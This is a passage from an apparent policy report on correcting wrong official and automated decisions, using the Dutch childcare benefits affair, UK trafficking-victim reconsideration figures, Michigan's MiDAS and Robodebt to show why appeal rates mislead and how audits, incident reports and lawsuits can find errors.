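The commission recommended that officials identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal or policy problems and report them to the department. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's reform recommendations, at least in principle. A bank could do something similar with trafficking alerts. If it reopened one touring sex worker's account without telling the team that maintains the software, the next woman with the same travel pattern could lose hers.

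The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that an appeal can fail even if a person has notice, reasons and an independent judge. The tax authority demanded that parents repay large sums, often over small errors in their claims. The highest administrative court upheld this approach for years and changed course only in October 2019.

Correcting the damage has taken much longer. About 60% of affected parents received the minimum payment of €30,000, and the rest received more. A flat minimum spares parents from proving every loss, but it will not cover all their losses. By June 2026, parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for additional damage, and the government expected more, according to a later document from Officiële Bekendmakingen.

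### When officials do not recognise a victim

The benefits cases concern people wrongly accused. Figures from the UK's National Referral Mechanism (NRM) cover the opposite error, in which officials fail to recognise a trafficking victim. Home Office staff make NRM decisions, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of machine alerts or how people respond to them.

Only police, a council or another authorised organisation can refer a person to the NRM, and adults must consent to being referred. Officials first decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a victim. If so, she may get accommodation, money and a support worker while officials gather information for a conclusive decision on the balance of probabilities.

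The table combines annual figures from the Home Office's *Modern slavery* (2026) with the department's quarterly figures for early 2026. The requests shown are only those that officials agreed to reconsider.

| Period and stage | Negative decisions | Requests for reconsideration | Reconsidered decisions that turned positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, reasonable grounds | 9,286 | 865 | 79% |
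| 2025, conclusive grounds | 8,571 | 663 | 77% |
| January–March 2026, reasonable grounds | 2,114 | 284 | 84% |
| January–March 2026, conclusive grounds | 1,834 | 253 | 88% |

Each row covers slightly different groups of people because some outcomes come from earlier requests. The Home Office also warns that a reversal does not necessarily mean the first decision was wrong, since most people supply new information. In a separate Home Office analysis of 300 requests from early 2025, 76% were accepted solely because of new evidence and another 22% because of concerns that officials had not followed the guidance.

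A wrongful rejection can harm a victim even if new evidence later reverses it. Officials may have applied the rules correctly and still rejected a frightened woman who could not explain what had happened until a support worker helped her. Positive decisions made on reconsideration also tend to be confirmed at the conclusive stage. *A second chance to be seen and protected* (2025), a briefing from the UK research centre Modern Slavery PEC, reports that 70% of conclusive decisions were positive for people who had passed the first stage only after reconsideration. Of all conclusive decisions in 2025, 66% were positive.

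Reconsideration lacks some of the features of a working appeal. The Home Office decides whether to reopen its own decision and what the new decision should be. The usual deadline is 30 days, but an interim policy has let officials consider later requests since March 2026. In September 2025 the department also limited reconsideration for people facing removal from the country, as the lawyer Shalini Patel explains in *Home Office limits reconsideration requests for trafficking victims facing removal*.

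### Why appeal figures can mislead

The 79% figure is not an error rate for all negative decisions at the first NRM stage, because people with strong new evidence are more likely to ask for reconsideration and officials choose which requests to accept. The Home Office does not publish the number of requests it turns down.

We can infer little from the 79% reversal rate about people who did not request reconsideration. The rate amounts to about 683 reversals from 865 requests. If each reversal corrected a real mistake and every other negative decision in 2025 was right, only about 7% of the 9,286 were wrong. If the others were wrong as often as the reconsidered ones, the figure was 79%. The published data are compatible with both.

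Michigan is unusual because the state later checked cases that nobody had appealed. Its auditor had found that appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings, and Open Minds reported the other 92% as the software's error rate. The later review reversed 70% of unappealed findings. The two figures may cover somewhat different periods, but they suggest that appeals overstated the error rate. They also show that most people who did not appeal had good grounds to do so.

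A small number of appeals is also poor evidence that decisions are sound. In 2020, officials reconsidered 325 trafficking rejections and issued 1,213, or about one reconsideration for every four rejections, according to *Majority of trafficking claims later found to be positive after reconsideration* (2021), by the non-profit After Exploitation. In 2025 there was about one accepted reconsideration request for every 12 rejections. The counts may not be fully comparable, but the falling share could mean that decisions had improved or that victims were struggling to find help or meet the deadline. After Exploitation pointed out that victims had no guarantee of an advocate for a first-stage request.

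Specialist help with a referral seems to matter. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, 81% of first-stage decisions were positive when a specialist charity or similar organisation made the referral, compared with 62% when the police did, according to Kalayaan's *Briefing* (2026). Kalayaan, a charity that supports migrant domestic workers, attributes the difference to better referrals and help with gathering evidence, but charities may also meet people with stronger cases.

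The number of appeals can also rise for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Requests to the IOPC rose by 24% in a year when it also made its guidance for complainants clearer.

### Audits, incident reports and court claims

Auditors can check closed alerts even when nobody has complained. They take a random sample of alerts that reviewers passed or dismissed, judge each one from outside evidence without seeing the reviewer's decision, and then compare the two judgments.

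Wrongly passed alerts are fairly easy to count this way. In the earlier example, a first reviewer passed 144 correct alerts and 490 wrong ones. A random sample of 100 passed alerts would contain about 77 wrong ones. If auditors could establish which alerts in the sample were wrong, they could estimate the share of wrong alerts among all those passed to within roughly eight percentage points.

Victims whose alerts were dismissed are harder to count. The same reviewer dismissed 506 alerts, 16 of which were correct. A sample of 100 would contain about three of those 16, and the unit could conclude only that it had missed between 4 and 40 victims. Checking all 506 at 12 minutes each would take 101 hours, but might find victims who still needed help. Auditors would also have to sample unflagged advertisements to find victims the software had missed.

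Michigan's review of unappealed cases was in effect a very large audit, and it produced the clearest results of any method here. It reversed about 44,000 fraud findings. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, and even if 92% of those ended in the person's favour, that would be only about 4,600. But the audit came two years after the automatic findings had stopped, too late to spare people the original accusation. A regular audit could have exposed the averaging error much sooner.

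In England and Wales, an independent panel reviews completed modern slavery cases with the Crown Prosecution Service. The panel drew lessons about gathering evidence but did not calculate an error rate. Its first report led to changes in training and guidance. The Modern Slavery Policy and Evidence Centre proposes reviving panels to check negative decisions under the National Referral Mechanism. These panels could find unrecognised victims who never asked for reconsideration.

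Incident reporting relies on staff to record mistakes and near misses. It could expose problems that an audit of decisions would overlook, such as a cancelled alert that still reaches armed officers. The closest figures come from the IOPC, which received 7,088 referrals from police forces in 2025–26 and opened 316 independent investigations. These figures cover all kinds of police work and do not show whether reporting prevented repeat mistakes. Staff also might not report a visit to an independent sex worker in which nobody was hurt, because they may not regard it as an incident.

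Lawsuits have the strongest record of forcing organisations to change. Robodebt continued despite many tribunal decisions against it, but ended after the 2019 court ruling, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed. Robert Williams's lawsuit changed Detroit's arrest rules. But lawsuits are slow, and some people sue too late. Michigan used MiDAS to examine claims going back to 2007, but only people whose money the state had seized since September 2012 could seek damages, according to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). A trafficking victim is even less likely to sue over an alert that a reviewer dismissed, because she will probably never learn that it existed.
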